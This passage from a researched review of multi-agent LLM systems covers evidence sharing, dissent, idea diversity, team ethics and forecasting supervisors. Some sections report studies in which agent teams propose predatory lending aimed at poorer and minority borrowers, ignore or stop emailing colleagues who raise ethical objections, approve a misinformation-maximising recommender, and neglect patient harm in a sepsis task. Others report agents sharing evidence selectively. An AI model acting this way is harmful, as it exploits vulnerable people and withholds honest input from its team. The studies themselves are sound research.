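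Anthropic concludes that making agents more trusting across the board would reduce their distrust of lone dissenters but make them more vulnerable to false reports. In a companion test, an agent made decisions using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, accuracy fell to 62% for the Sonnet models but stayed near 85% for Mythos 5.

### Facts, verdicts and probabilities

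The single agent gets a near-perfect score because it has all the facts. A lead agent can gather them too, but only if its analysts pass on their evidence. In the hiring example, if the analysts passed on only their verdicts, L would receive three for Tom and could not tell from them that Ines is better.

Asking for the strength of each preference can help. Count each fact as one point, positive for Ines and negative for Tom. The common facts alone give −2, and each analyst, who also has one private fact, reports −1. L can work out that each private fact must be worth +1, so the full total is −2 + 3 = +1, in favour of Ines. The general version uses log-odds, the logarithm of the odds on an outcome:

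ℓ = ℓ₀ + Σᵢ (ℓᵢ − ℓ₀)

Here ℓ₀ comes from the common facts and ℓᵢ is analyst i's own estimate. Chu and Shen (2026) tested this method in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* and call it corrected Bayesian pooling. It recovers the exact answer if the private facts are independent evidence, meaning that once the outcome and the common facts are known, knowing one private fact doesn't help predict another.

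It fails when facts matter only in combination. Suppose a₁ knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, a₂ knows which one arrived, and both types are equally likely. Each analyst correctly gives a 50% chance of a match, whatever it has seen. Those two estimates tell L nothing, while the two connector types would settle the matter. Chu and Shen measure what the estimates leave out as:

Δ = I(Y; U | S, P)

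This is the information that the private facts U add about the outcome Y when L already has the common facts S and the reported probabilities P. It is zero for independent evidence and one bit for the connectors, which is all there was to know about Y. In a test with 60 pairs of orders and products, pooling the probabilities gave 44 right answers, while forwarding the specifications to a model gave 60.

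Analysts may also not know which of their facts matter. In another test, one agent held a table of up to 64 entries and another knew which entry the decision needed. With a limit of 64 tokens, the agents got the right answer in 74 of 100 cases when the first sent as many entries as would fit, and in all 100 when the second began by asking for the entry it needed. An agent can also misuse complete evidence. Given a compressed table of 1,024 entries, a Qwen model answered 22 of 25 questions correctly, and it needed a larger allowance for reasoning to get all 25. These tasks were small and synthetic, but they show why a lead agent may need to ask questions as well as collect reports.

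### HiddenBench

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) presents HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden profiles. In one, four agents choose where to send people in an emergency. One agent knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Together these facts rule out the bridge, but neither does so alone.

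Across 15 models, agents that each had part of the evidence were right 30.1% of the time after discussion, while a single agent with all the facts was right 80.7% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best in groups, at 67.1%. All 15 models are now old, but the follow-up experiments help explain why the groups did worse.

Li and colleagues first tried different prompts with GPT-4.1 on three tasks, where its groups normally scored about 20%. Telling agents that their information might differ raised this to 36.7%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7%. Adding one agent told to dissent raised GPT-4.1's score from 23.3% to 49.2%, but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%. A devil's advocate is therefore an unreliable way to get agents to share private facts.

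They then separated sharing from reasoning on 18 tasks:

| Procedure | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| A secretary agent summarises each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Each agent gives one or two facts and an objection to the leading option for two rounds, then all vote | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| The software adds all of an agent's facts to its first message | 92.6% | 98.2% |

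The bottom row shows that these models could usually combine the facts once they had them. The secretary helped less because a summary can only contain what agents have already disclosed. A lead agent that reads a discussion and writes it up has the same limitation.

The scores for ordinary discussion look suspiciously low compared with the 55.0% that Gemini 2.5 Flash scored on the full benchmark, so the improvements in the table probably overstate what the same changes would do elsewhere. Still, agents scored above 90% with full disclosure, so the main problem was almost certainly that they hadn't shared all their evidence.

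### Arguments can get in the way

*Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026) repeated HiddenBench with four agents on a newer model, Qwen3.8-27B, and varied what the agents exchanged. The cost column shows how many separate agents could run on the same number of generated tokens.

| What the agents exchange | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Messages on a shared board | 36.9% | 8.6 |
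| Answers and reasons, two rounds | 68.8% | 8.8 |
| Answers and reasons, three rounds, with a hint that members hold different facts | 84.1% | 11.1 |
| Discussion, with every agent's facts attached | 88.1% | 7.9 |
| Private facts only | 95.9% | 6.2 |

Exchanging only facts was the most accurate of these five methods and used the smallest budget. It roughly matched a single agent with all the facts and an equal budget, which scored 94.2%; the difference was about one task in 65. A sixth method, in which agents passed on their facts and the shared record also included everyone's facts, did slightly better, with 97.2% accuracy on a budget of 6.0.

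The last two rows of the table are the most useful for designing a lead agent's inputs. In both, the agents could see every fact, but accuracy was nearly eight points lower when they also saw arguments. He et al. found cases in which another agent's argument misled an agent that already had all the evidence. An analyst's conclusion drawn from only some of the facts can apparently mislead L even when L has the facts to refute it.

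He and colleagues also let agents choose their own lead agent. Each could read one message or give its reading allowance to another agent. In about a third of runs, one agent collected enough allowances to read everything. Allowing these transfers raised accuracy from 49.6% to 67.7%, but the agents spent about two thirds of their tokens on negotiating and waiting. When the designers named the reader in advance, accuracy was 86.3% at roughly half the cost. Of the six models tested this way, only Qwen3.8-27B regularly concentrated the allowances in one agent, so a developer who wants a lead agent should appoint one.

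### When agents keep quiet

An agent can also know the right answer and not say so. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, built a mathematical model of this problem. Each agent has a private belief and makes a public statement, and either can be right or wrong. In every round, an agent sees what others stated and which answer has the majority. Four behaviours then determine what happens:

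- An agent that disagrees with the majority withholds its view, and states the majority's answer instead, with probability c.
- If it does so, it comes to believe that answer with probability a. Mansuri and colleagues call this internalisation.
- An agent that states its own belief reconsiders with probability ρd, where d is the share of visible statements that differ from its own.
- An agent that reconsiders arrives at the right answer with probability r.

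Suppose almost everyone is wrong, and a small share Z of the agents is privately right. Each of these agents faces a wrong majority. A fraction c of them go along with it in public, and of those, 1 − a keep the right belief in private. That leaves:

c(1 − a)Z

The other 1 − c speak up. Everyone they can see disagrees with them, so d = 1. They reconsider with probability ρ, and with probability 1 − r they end up wrong. The share that speaks up and stays right is:

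(1 − c)[1 − ρ(1 − r)]Z

Speaking up also makes some of the wrong agents think again. The share of right statements is (1 − c)Z, so wrong agents reconsider with probability ρ(1 − c)Z, and a fraction r of those become right:

ρr(1 − c)Z

Adding the three terms and dividing by Z gives the factor by which the minority grows each round:

Λ = c(1 − a) + (1 − c)[1 − ρ(1 − r) + ρr] = 1 − ca + (1 − c)γ, where γ = ρ(2r − 1)

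(In the full model, agents respond to statements from the previous round, which changes the speed of growth but not the point at which it stops.) The minority grows if Λ is above 1, which requires (1 − c)γ > ca. Solving for c gives the critical withholding rate:

c* = γ / (γ + a)

The net correction rate, γ, measures how strongly agents tend to move towards the truth when they reconsider. Agents in the martingale argument have no such upward drift. If reconsidering is no better than chance, γ is zero or negative, and honesty alone is not enough to lead the team to the truth.

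If ρ = 1 and r = 0.8, then γ = 0.6. With a = 0.5, the critical rate is 0.6 / 1.1 ≈ 0.55. When agents withhold 40% of the time, Λ is 1.16, and a minority of 5% grows to 5.8% in one round. When they withhold 70% of the time, Λ is 0.83, and the minority shrinks to about 4.2%. If a rises to 0.9, the critical rate falls to 0.6 / 1.5 = 0.40, so a team that withholds half the time can no longer recover, as it could at a = 0.5.

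The threshold concerns teams that start out wrong. Above it, a team that starts with enough right members can still finish right. If agents never internalise what they say (a = 0), the threshold rises to 1, because agents that conform in public keep the right answer in private and can state it later.

### Measuring the rates

Mansuri and colleagues estimated these rates for nine models, from GPT-4o-mini to Gemini 3.8 Flash. In their main task, five agents had to choose between two job candidates. The shared briefing favoured the weaker candidate, and zero to three agents had enough private findings to see that the other candidate was stronger. Over three rounds, each agent made a public recommendation and could reveal one finding per round.

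Each round, the software also asked every agent for a private answer in a separate call. An agent had a chance to dissent when its last private answer conflicted with the visible majority. If it then publicly stated the majority's answer, that counted as withholding, and if it also gave that answer privately, that counted as internalisation. The estimate of γ compared how often agents facing dissent moved from wrong to right with how often they moved from right to wrong. A Bayesian method turned the counts into estimates with uncertainty ranges, allowing for differences in withholding between tasks.

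Withholding was lowest when agents were told to state their honest answer even if everyone disagreed, and highest when they were told that the team valued agreement and would judge them partly on cohesion. Across 45 combinations of model, instruction and reasoning setting, discussion improved accuracy less as withholding rose further above the team's own threshold. The same pattern appeared on HiddenBench and a medical benchmark, but was unclear on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require linking several documents.

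Models that reason before answering withheld less than the others, but they stayed above their thresholds under every instruction because they internalised more. When Mansuri and colleagues switched reasoning off in five models and set it to the minimum in a sixth, withholding did not change consistently, and internalisation fell or stayed level. Net correction and the gain from discussion rose in all six. The researchers suggest that an agent that goes along with the group in public but keeps its own answer in private can still correct the group later.

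Reasoning models also shared evidence selectively. They tended to reveal findings that supported their own recommendation, which for most agents was the weaker candidate. GPT-4o-mini shared the decisive evidence more often and gained more from discussion, although it was the weaker model and was worse at using that evidence. Reasoning could still help a team if a lead agent made its analysts disclose everything, which would remove the selective sharing and keep the better use of evidence.

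### How far the withholding model goes

An agent can be counted as "withholding" without staying silent. If it reads a new finding, changes its mind and joins the majority in the same round, it counts as having withheld its view and internalised the majority's. In most of the rounds where reasoning models were counted as withholding, the visible evidence supported the majority and the agent's private answer had also moved to the majority's. Those agents may have been following the evidence they could see, which was misleading because other agents had not revealed theirs.

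An experiment that controlled the agents' public statements supports the same conclusion. When the software made every agent state the majority's answer, the benefit of discussion almost disappeared in all four models tested. When it published every agent's private answer instead, only GPT-4o-mini improved. The other three models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, were already giving the same answers in public as in private, so for them the failure to share facts seems to be a bigger problem than the hiding of opinions.

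The equations do not represent facts, and they underestimate how often a wrong team recovers. Mansuri and colleagues attribute the extra recoveries to private evidence reaching the group. They also warn that a private answer, the one a model gives when told nobody will see it, may not be what the model believes, if it believes anything. The main task had two options and a strict message format that left no room for free argument, so the estimated rates may not carry over to open discussion. The threshold is most useful as a reminder that asking for dissent works only if agents can still change their minds for good reasons.

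### When one agent has everything

Pooling the facts does not guarantee a good decision either. *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, July 2026) compared a single agent that received all the information, perfectly merged, with teams whose members each saw only part of the problem. In the hardest setting, a lead agent and two workers discussed how to divide ten jobs among themselves within limits on time, budget and other resources, and the lead agent made the final decision. A plan that broke any limit scored zero, and the best possible plan scored 100.

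| Model | Team, partial information | One agent, all information | Team, all information |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 80.3 | 91.7 | 95.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53.5 | 79.8 | 87.8 |
| GLM-4.7 | 60.1 | 58.5 | 79.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 49.7 | 40.5 | 55.0 |

The single agent did better with the two stronger models but slightly worse with GLM-4.7 and GPT-4.1-mini. Each score has a standard error of about five points, so neither of the team's two small leads is convincing. GPT-4.1-mini showed a clearer team advantage when the agents could use a calculator and a solver, scoring 68.0 as a team with partial information and 44.8 as a single agent with all of it. On simpler tasks, in which two agents planned a menu, the single agent always did better.

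In one failed plan, the single agent had all the facts but still made an error. It noticed that three jobs would take a worker seven units of time when the worker had only six, then assigned all three anyway. In the team, agents rejected proposals that exceeded their own limits.

However, the single agent had only one attempt, while the team could talk for up to six rounds, and Wang and colleagues had turned off the models' internal reasoning. The single agent might have caught the mistake if it had checked its plan again. Hao and colleagues' debate experiment showed how much agents can change their answers by reconsidering alone. A fair test would give the single agent as many chances to check its plan as the team had.

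With all four models, the team with all the information did best. This suggests that a lead agent should first collect the analysts' evidence, then share all of it with them and have them check the draft decision against it.

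## Ideas and proposals written by teams

The agents that divided ten jobs among themselves could check each plan against fixed limits on time and money. Agents can rarely check a research idea or a business strategy this way, and many different answers can be good. A team may keep returning to the same few ideas, or it may send out a plan that no agent has examined as a whole.

### Measuring the range of ideas

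In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents write research proposals on 20 machine-learning topics, such as robotics and causal reasoning. Most groups had three agents, all running on DeepSeek-V3. The agents talked for four rounds, then one of them wrote a proposal with a hypothesis, a method and a plan of experiments. Each type of group held 50 separate sessions per topic and so produced 1,000 proposals.

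Their main measure of variety is the Vendi score. An embedding model turns each proposal into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a table records how similar each of the n proposals is to every other. If λᵢ are the eigenvalues of that table divided by n, the score is:

V = exp(−Σᵢ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

A set of identical proposals scores 1 for variety, and a set of n proposals with nothing in common scores n. Four proposals score 2 if they form two pairs of duplicates and the pairs have nothing in common. Five doctoral students in AI judged which of two sets of proposals was more varied, and the score matched the majority's choice 87% of the time.

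The score measures how much final proposals differ between separate sessions, so a low score means that a type of group keeps arriving at similar ideas. It doesn't measure how many ideas the agents raised and dropped during a session.

### What a leader does to the range

| Type of group | All topics pooled | Within a topic |
|---|---|---|
| Three first-year students | 8.08 | 2.76 |
| Leader with two collaborators | 6.93 | 2.29 |
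| Senior expert, mid-career researcher and student | 6.08 | 2.53 |
| Three equals, "naive" | 5.57 | 3.09 or 1.66 |
| AI, biology and medical experts | 4.65 | 2.20 |

The pooled scores also reflect differences between topics, so the second column better shows whether a group repeats itself. The paper's text describes a collapse in the groups with a leader, but they rank second of five in the pooled scores.

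The cleanest comparison between groups with and without a leader comes from a test of the model's randomness setting. Three senior researchers talking as equals scored 3.39 at a low setting, 3.09 at the usual one and 3.45 at a high one. Groups with a leader scored 2.79, 2.29 and 2.79 respectively. The differences between the two kinds of group are very large, with a Cohen's d (the difference divided by the typical spread between topics) of 1.6 to 2.8.

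Some other figures conflict with this. One of the paper's comparisons implies that the "naive" equals scored only 1.66, below the groups with a leader. In one place the paper describes these agents as having no defined roles, and in another as senior researchers, which may explain the discrepancy. The students' scores also range from 2.2 to 2.9 across experiments. A leader can narrow a group's ideas, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

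The transcripts suggest how teams with a leader converge. In a session on reinforcement learning, the leader told one collaborator to examine how agents explore and the other to examine scaling. Neither collaborator suggested another direction, and the final proposal combined the two assignments. In a session without a leader, a student raised a new problem by asking how researchers can check causal assumptions when they don't know the true causal structure. Collaborators' messages had an average similarity of 0.63 to the leader's opening message, while students' messages had an average similarity of 0.44 to the first student's message. Collaborators began with phrases such as "Building on" in about 61% of sessions and with open disagreement in fewer than 1%.

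Much of that deference probably came from the prompts, which told collaborators to follow the leader's assignments and build on others' ideas. Collaborators also wrote only 337 words per session in total, compared with 1,203 for the students. So the experiment shows what happens when a leader sets the direction before anyone else speaks. A leader that first asked each collaborator for an idea might narrow the range less.

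Seniority by itself doesn't seem to be the cause. In groups of equals, agents described as senior researchers scored 3.02 and those described as juniors 2.89. The leaderless groups of experts from three fields also scored low. Each contained an AI researcher, a biologist and a medical researcher, whatever the topic, and their neuroscience titles kept combining multi-scale modelling, synaptic plasticity and clinical uses. The roles probably fixed much of the subject matter in advance.

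The students' 50 sessions produced more varied proposals, but the typical one was less original, according to grades from DeepSeek-V3, the model that had written them. It graded 60 proposals from each type of group on a ten-point scale. The students' proposals scored lowest for novelty, at 6.48 compared with 7.08 under a leader, and highest for practicality, at 7.95 compared with 6.43.

### Group size, blind writing and mixed models

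Increasing the group from three agents to seven raised the within-topic score only slightly, from 3.09 to 3.32 (7%). Chen and colleagues divide each score by the number of agents and treat the resulting fall, from 1.03 to 0.47, as a loss of efficiency. But each session produces one proposal however many agents take part, so there is no reason to expect variety between sessions to grow in proportion to group size.

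The paper's advice on communication is harder to support. It recommends having agents write alone before they talk, or splitting them into subgroups, and some of its charts show more variety early in such discussions. But in a controlled comparison, final proposals from groups of senior researchers scored 2.67 when the agents wrote alone first and 3.13 when they could read everything from the start (d = 2.21). Full visibility scored higher on all 20 topics. Groups of students scored about 2.2 either way. With GPT-5.1, writing alone first scored 2.53 and full visibility 2.82, although the paper's third format, "standard", scored only 1.66.

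This may be because agents on the same model write similar first drafts when they work alone. Conversation may then take each session in a different direction, depending on what the agents happen to say. The sessions would then differ more from each other even if the agents within each one became more alike.

*Exploring Design of Multi-Agent LLM Dialogues for Research Ideation* (2025) found that more agents, longer exchanges and more varied personas each increased the diversity of ideas.

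Chen and colleagues also built groups that mixed DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. On five topics, mixing models raised variety by 34% for the experts from three fields and by 15% for groups with a leader, though the 15% gain could be chance. The students showed no gain on these topics, and the paper concludes that mixing models mainly helps groups with authority or expert roles. But on all 20 topics, student groups with mixed models scored 3.40, which was 23% higher than student groups using only DeepSeek-V3.

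### Sameness without messages

Agents can produce the same idea without influencing each other. In an early version of Anthropic's game-building experiment, 30 agents on the same model started at the same time, and 18 of them created a code branch called "mvp-game-loop". If the agents had announced their branch names one at a time, the result would have looked like herding. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", though agents in separate runs presumably couldn't copy each other's titles.

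To show that communication narrowed a set of proposals, researchers need a control group with the same number of agents, model, prompts and material, in which the agents can't see each other's work. In this case, three agents could each write notes on a topic alone, and one agent could then turn all three sets into a proposal. If, after 50 such sessions per topic, the control scored 3.1 and groups that talked scored 2.3, the messages would have reduced the range. If both scored 2.3, the sameness would be due to the model and its instructions. Both groups must also produce the same number of proposals, since a larger set is more likely to contain something different.

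Chen and colleagues report no control group in which agents work without talking, so their study compares ways of talking but can't show whether talking itself narrows the range of ideas. Their evidence therefore doesn't fully support the paper's claim that the structure of interaction, rather than a weakness in the model, causes the collapse.

Agents could even widen the range of ideas by using messages to divide up the options. Anthropic asked a large group of agents to each build something impressive. Over half chose either a ray tracer, which renders images by following rays of light, or a compiler that can compile its own code. The agents could have asked what the others were building, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

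### Better for the client, worse for everyone else

A team can also overlook an obligation that no agent has been assigned. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams with single agents on ten consulting requests and two software projects. Business goals conflicted with ethics in every task, and the consulting requests drew on real US enforcement cases. In the consulting teams, agents with roles such as financial analyst or web-search intern emailed each other, and a communications director wrote the proposal. The single agent received the list of roles and simulated the discussion itself.

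Language models graded the proposals for business value and ethics. The ethics criteria came from the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. With Claude Opus 4.1, teams scored 0.55 higher than single agents on business value and 0.48 lower on ethics, on scales from 0 to 1. Single agents refused more requests, and refusals received the top ethics score, but excluding them narrowed the ethics gap only from 2.92 to 2.27 points on the original seven-point scale (d = 1.59). Crowdworkers who rated 74 proposals also scored teams lower on ethics, 0.38 versus 0.72.

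In one request, a bank wanted to raise its lending profits by 25%. Its most profitable customers included poorer households and minority borrowers who refinanced often and paid late fees. A single agent refused to target them and proposed fairer products, scoring 2 out of 7 for business and 7 for ethics. A team proposed targeting postcodes where household incomes were below $45,000, with loans designed for refinancing every 18 months. Its proposal scored 5.5 for business and 2.5 for ethics. Some of the team's agents had raised ethical concerns, but the proposal reflected them only in a plan to document the bank's reasons in case regulators objected.

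Shen and colleagues trace these results to the way the teams divided the work. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, rarely considered ethics. When other agents objected, their colleagues ignored them and sometimes stopped emailing them. In a software team building a news recommender, one agent proposed a strategy that maximised misinformation. A second agent had written a more balanced algorithm, but approved the strategy without mentioning that the two conflicted.

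Dividing the work broadened the search for solutions. On a task about treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, 24 of 50 single agents built a system that simply asked a language model for a decision, while teams tried a wider mix of methods. On the news task, 30 of 50 single agents combined a model with fixed safeguards, while 37 of 50 teams relied on a model alone.

The gap depends on the model. With Opus 4.5, it nearly disappeared on the consulting and sepsis tasks but stayed the same size on the news task. GPT-4.1 teams showed no clear gap because single agents also scored low on ethics. GPT-5 mini teams often did worse on business because they failed to format their emails correctly.

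### Nobody's job

Social psychologists use the term diffusion of responsibility for people's tendency to do less about a problem when others could also deal with it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether something similar happens in teams of agents, using newer Claude models and versions of the same tasks. In the software teams, a manager divided each project among eight coders, who had no direct contact with each other.

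For the sepsis task, the team had to build a program that decides which patients to treat. Treatment costs $4,000 and discharge $500, and a missed case is fatal. The instructions asked for at least 95% of sepsis cases to be caught at an average cost of no more than $1,000. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so even a perfect program that treated 27 of those and nobody else would cost:

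(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445

The budget covered treatment for only 14 patients, so each team had to decide which goal to give up. Teams on Mythos Preview had a catch rate 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's, so they missed about 17 more of the 28 patients. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. A small gap on one task doesn't guarantee a small gap on another. On the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

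Srinivasan and colleagues then changed the teams. The table shows safety scores relative to the ordinary team, in percentage points, across all five models.

| Arrangement | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | +24.1 | +12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Team with a safety document | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Team with both a lead and a document | +31.8 | +8.5 |

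The safety lead was one of the eight coders, and was responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any file. Before dividing up the work, the manager wrote the safety document, which set out requirements for the finished system. Using the lead and the document together was the most reliable remedy. Either one alone gave uneven results, and on the news task the lead alone had almost no effect.

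A group chat helped Mythos Preview a great deal on sepsis but made Opus 4.6 slightly worse. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Telling every coder to take responsibility for safety did not reliably close it either.

To find out why teams did worse, Srinivasan and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished system on real data, noticed that it was harming patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did these things less often than the single agent, even though any of their nine agents could have done them. When a regression controlled for all three behaviours, the single agent's advantage on sepsis fell from 24.1 points to 3.9. Controlling for attempts to fix the problem accounted for about two thirds of that drop.

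This is good evidence for diffusion of responsibility on the sepsis task, but the 84% does not measure cause and effect, because the researchers assigned team structures at random and only observed the testing and fixing. The model reading the transcripts also had access to each run's result, which could have biased its judgement, although it had to support every finding with a quotation. On the news task, the same behaviours accounted for only 16% of the gap, a share that could be due to chance.

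The safety document seems to work differently. It hardly changed how often agents tested the system or noticed harm, and the three behaviours accounted for only 6% of its benefit on sepsis. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made agents more cautious in their own parts of the program.

### An owner for a duty

These results support giving one agent clear responsibility for a particular duty rather than putting one agent in charge of everything. The failing software teams already had a central manager. Requiring coders to refer safety concerns to that manager or having the manager review all the work did not close the gap. The safety lead was a coder who could act on a problem directly.

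Other comparisons also give little support to central control in general. Shen and colleagues found that structure had little effect among 90 randomly generated consulting teams, and that hierarchical and hub-and-spoke teams scored slightly lower on both business and ethics. In Srinivasan and colleagues' later consulting tests, neither a flat team nor a hierarchy was clearly better with Opus 4.7. Under instructions that put business first, the hierarchy had the larger ethics gap in the main analysis (0.95 points, compared with 0.81 for the flat team), but the flat team had the larger gap in an analysis of only the four scenarios with complete data. With Opus 4.1, adding an ethics lead that had authority over the team but was outside its chain of command raised the team's ethics score above the single agent's. By contrast, naming a chief executive made little difference to the game-building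 teams at Anthropic. A central fact-checker helps only as far as it can judge the claims.

A safety lead can also have a drawback. In the two software tasks, a higher safety score generally meant a lower business score. A program that treated every patient would catch every case of sepsis, but it would also treat patients who don't have it. The lead made teams give more weight to the duty it owned. This is useful when teams would otherwise neglect that duty, but it is weak evidence that the lead improved their judgement overall. Srinivasan and colleagues did not test owners for other duties, such as checking a report's figures or keeping a minority view in the final text.

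## Research and forecasting systems in which one agent writes the conclusion

In most working research systems, one agent writes the final text. A minority view reaches the reader only if that agent has read it and includes it. The best evidence on how well agents do this job comes from forecasting, because their probabilities can be checked against what happened.

### Anthropic's research system

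Anthropic's *How we built our multi agent research system* (June 2025) describes the Research feature of its Claude assistant. A lead agent plans the work and starts several subagents that search in parallel. Each subagent summarizes its findings for the lead agent, which writes the report. Another agent then adds the citations.

Anthropic's research system, with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents, beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal test. Anthropic says such systems do best on requests that split into many independent searches, such as finding all the board members of a group of companies. They also use about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, according to ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic Built a Multi-Agent Research System*. Part of the gain may therefore come from reading more. The result is good evidence that a team finds more facts,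 but weak evidence that the lead agent weighs conflicting opinions well, because agents have little to disagree about when they are listing board members.

### Subagents and teammates in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, now offers both a leader-and-analyst structure and a hybrid. In the first, the main session acts as the lead agent and starts subagents. Each subagent begins with a fresh context and the lead agent's summary of the task. Anthropic notes that only the subagent's final message is returned. By default, subagents can start further subagents, up to three layers down, so a doubt raised in the third layer reaches the lead agent only if three successive reports include it.

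Claude Code can also start a "fork", a subagent that inherits the whole conversation so far. Anthropic says forks cost less than fresh subagents when a task needs that background. But forks are a poor source of second opinions, because they start from any view the lead agent has already written, such as that a company looks sound.

Claude Code's "agent teams", an experimental feature that is off by default, combine a lead agent with peer discussion. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* explains that teammates share a task list and message each other by name, while the lead agent assigns work and writes up the findings. The lead agent's control is limited, because when a teammate has to submit a plan before acting, the software approves it immediately without the lead agent's review.

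A user can also get a hybrid by accident. When teams are enabled, Claude may name a subagent without being asked. In an interactive session, this turns the subagent into a teammate. In an automated run, it remains a subagent but can exchange messages with other named subagents. A user who wants separate judgements should therefore turn teams off.

Anthropic recommends teams for diagnosing software faults. Its sample prompt gives five teammates different hypotheses and tells them to try to disprove each other's. Anthropic argues, without giving measurements, that a single investigator tends to settle on the first plausible theory, and that one that survives this debate is "much more likely to be the actual root cause". Assigning different hypotheses should slow convergence, but the same prompt also tells the team to update a shared document with whatever consensus emerges. When Dellibarda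 Varela and colleagues gave agents a shared document in a very similar task, the agents agreed more often and were less accurate.

### Reports that keep only the surviving claims

Claude Code can also use a script to coordinate agents. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* describes a built-in research command in which agents search from several angles, check one another's sources and vote on each claim. The resulting report leaves out claims that fail the vote. If the agents could not check a claim, perhaps because of a technical error, the report lists it as unverified instead of treating it as refuted.

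Nous Research, another AI laboratory, uses a similar method in its Hermes agent. The laboratory's *Dynamic Workflow* calls for independent attempts at a task, then has "refuters" challenge the resulting claims and keeps only those that survive.

This filter is sensible for dates and figures but risky for contested judgements. A lone analyst with a correct warning can lose the vote, and the reader will never learn of the warning. According to Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel*, the voters in Claude Code are all Claude sessions, so they are likely to share some blind spots. A developer could measure how often true claims are lost by planting surprising ones among the findings and counting how many the checkers remove.

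### Ten forecasts and a supervisor

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the hedge fund Bridgewater that estimates the probability of events. Ten agents, by default all running on OpenAI's o3 model, search the news separately, choosing their own queries. Each submits a probability and its reasoning. A supervisor agent looks for disagreements and runs further searches to settle them, for example to check a disputed fact or find how often similar events have happened. It then gives its own probability and rates its confidence that its change to the forecast is in the right direction. If its confidence is high, its probability replaces the mean of the ten. Otherwise the system keeps the mean. The system then applies a statistical correction to the result.

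The Brier score measures accuracy as the average squared gap between the probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

B = (1/n) Σᵢ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. These are the results on 498 questions from ForecastBench, a public benchmark:

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One forecast | 0.1182 or 0.1199 |
| Supervisor picks one of the ten | 0.1191 |
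| Supervisor reads all ten and gives its own figure | 0.1168 |
| Mean of the ten | 0.1140 |
| Median of the ten | 0.1138 |
| Supervisor that also searches, with the mean as a fallback | 0.1125 |
| Full system, with the correction | 0.1076 |

(The paper gives two scores for a single forecast, presumably from different samples.)

The diversity identity from the Zurich experiment guarantees that averaging helps here, with an expected gain equal to the variance of the ten forecasts. The gain of 0.004 to 0.006 implies that forecasts of the same event typically differed from their mean by six to eight percentage points.

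A lead agent that only read the forecasts did worse than a simple average of them. Alur and colleagues examined its reasoning and found that it gave too much weight to outliers. Asking it to pick the best forecast was hardly better than choosing one at random.

Searching seems to have given the supervisor new information. On 3.8% of questions, its forecast was closer to the outcome than all ten it had received, compared with 0.6% for the supervisor that read without searching. The mean of the ten forecasts can never be closer than all of them, because the outcome is 0 or 1 and a mean cannot fall outside the range of the numbers it averages.

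Even so, the evidence for the searching supervisor is weak. It beat the mean by only 0.0015, and Alur and colleagues report no significance test for that difference. It was also the only supervisor with the mean as a fallback. A supervisor that read without searching might have done about as well as the mean if the system had also ignored its less confident changes.

Two other results in the paper cast further doubt on the supervisor's value. The pipeline scored 0.1242 with o3 and no supervisor in a comparison of base models on 1,610 harder prediction-market questions, slightly better than the full system's 0.1258. On ForecastBench, the paper reports the same score, 0.1076, for the full system and for the statistical correction, which the text describes as applied to the plain mean. If that description is right, the supervisor added nothing once the correction was in place, and averaging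 and correction account for the whole improvement over a single forecast.

The whole system scored 0.1076 (lower is better), slightly ahead of the 0.1110 scored by expert human "superforecasters", though the difference could be chance (p = 0.15). On the prediction-market questions it did worse than the market prices, which scored 0.1106. Access to news mattered much more than the method of combining forecasts. On 64 live questions that closed within days, the system scored 0.1002 with search and 0.3609 without it.

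### One dissenter in five

Suppose the fund's five analysts estimate the chance that a company will miss a debt payment within a year. Four give estimates of 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.25. The fifth, a₄, has read the loan agreement and gives 0.70.

The mean is 0.28. A reader who sees only "28%" cannot tell whether the five analysts roughly agreed or one estimated a much higher risk than the others. The median is 0.20, and it would be the same if a₄'s estimate had been 0.26 or 0.99.

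Whether the median's resistance to outliers is an advantage depends on who produces the outliers. Among members of the public answering the ForecastBench questions, the median scored 0.1450 and the mean 0.1586, probably because some people gave careless extreme answers. The two scores differed by 0.0013 among superforecasters and by 0.0002 among the ten AI agents.

A third option is to report the disagreement:

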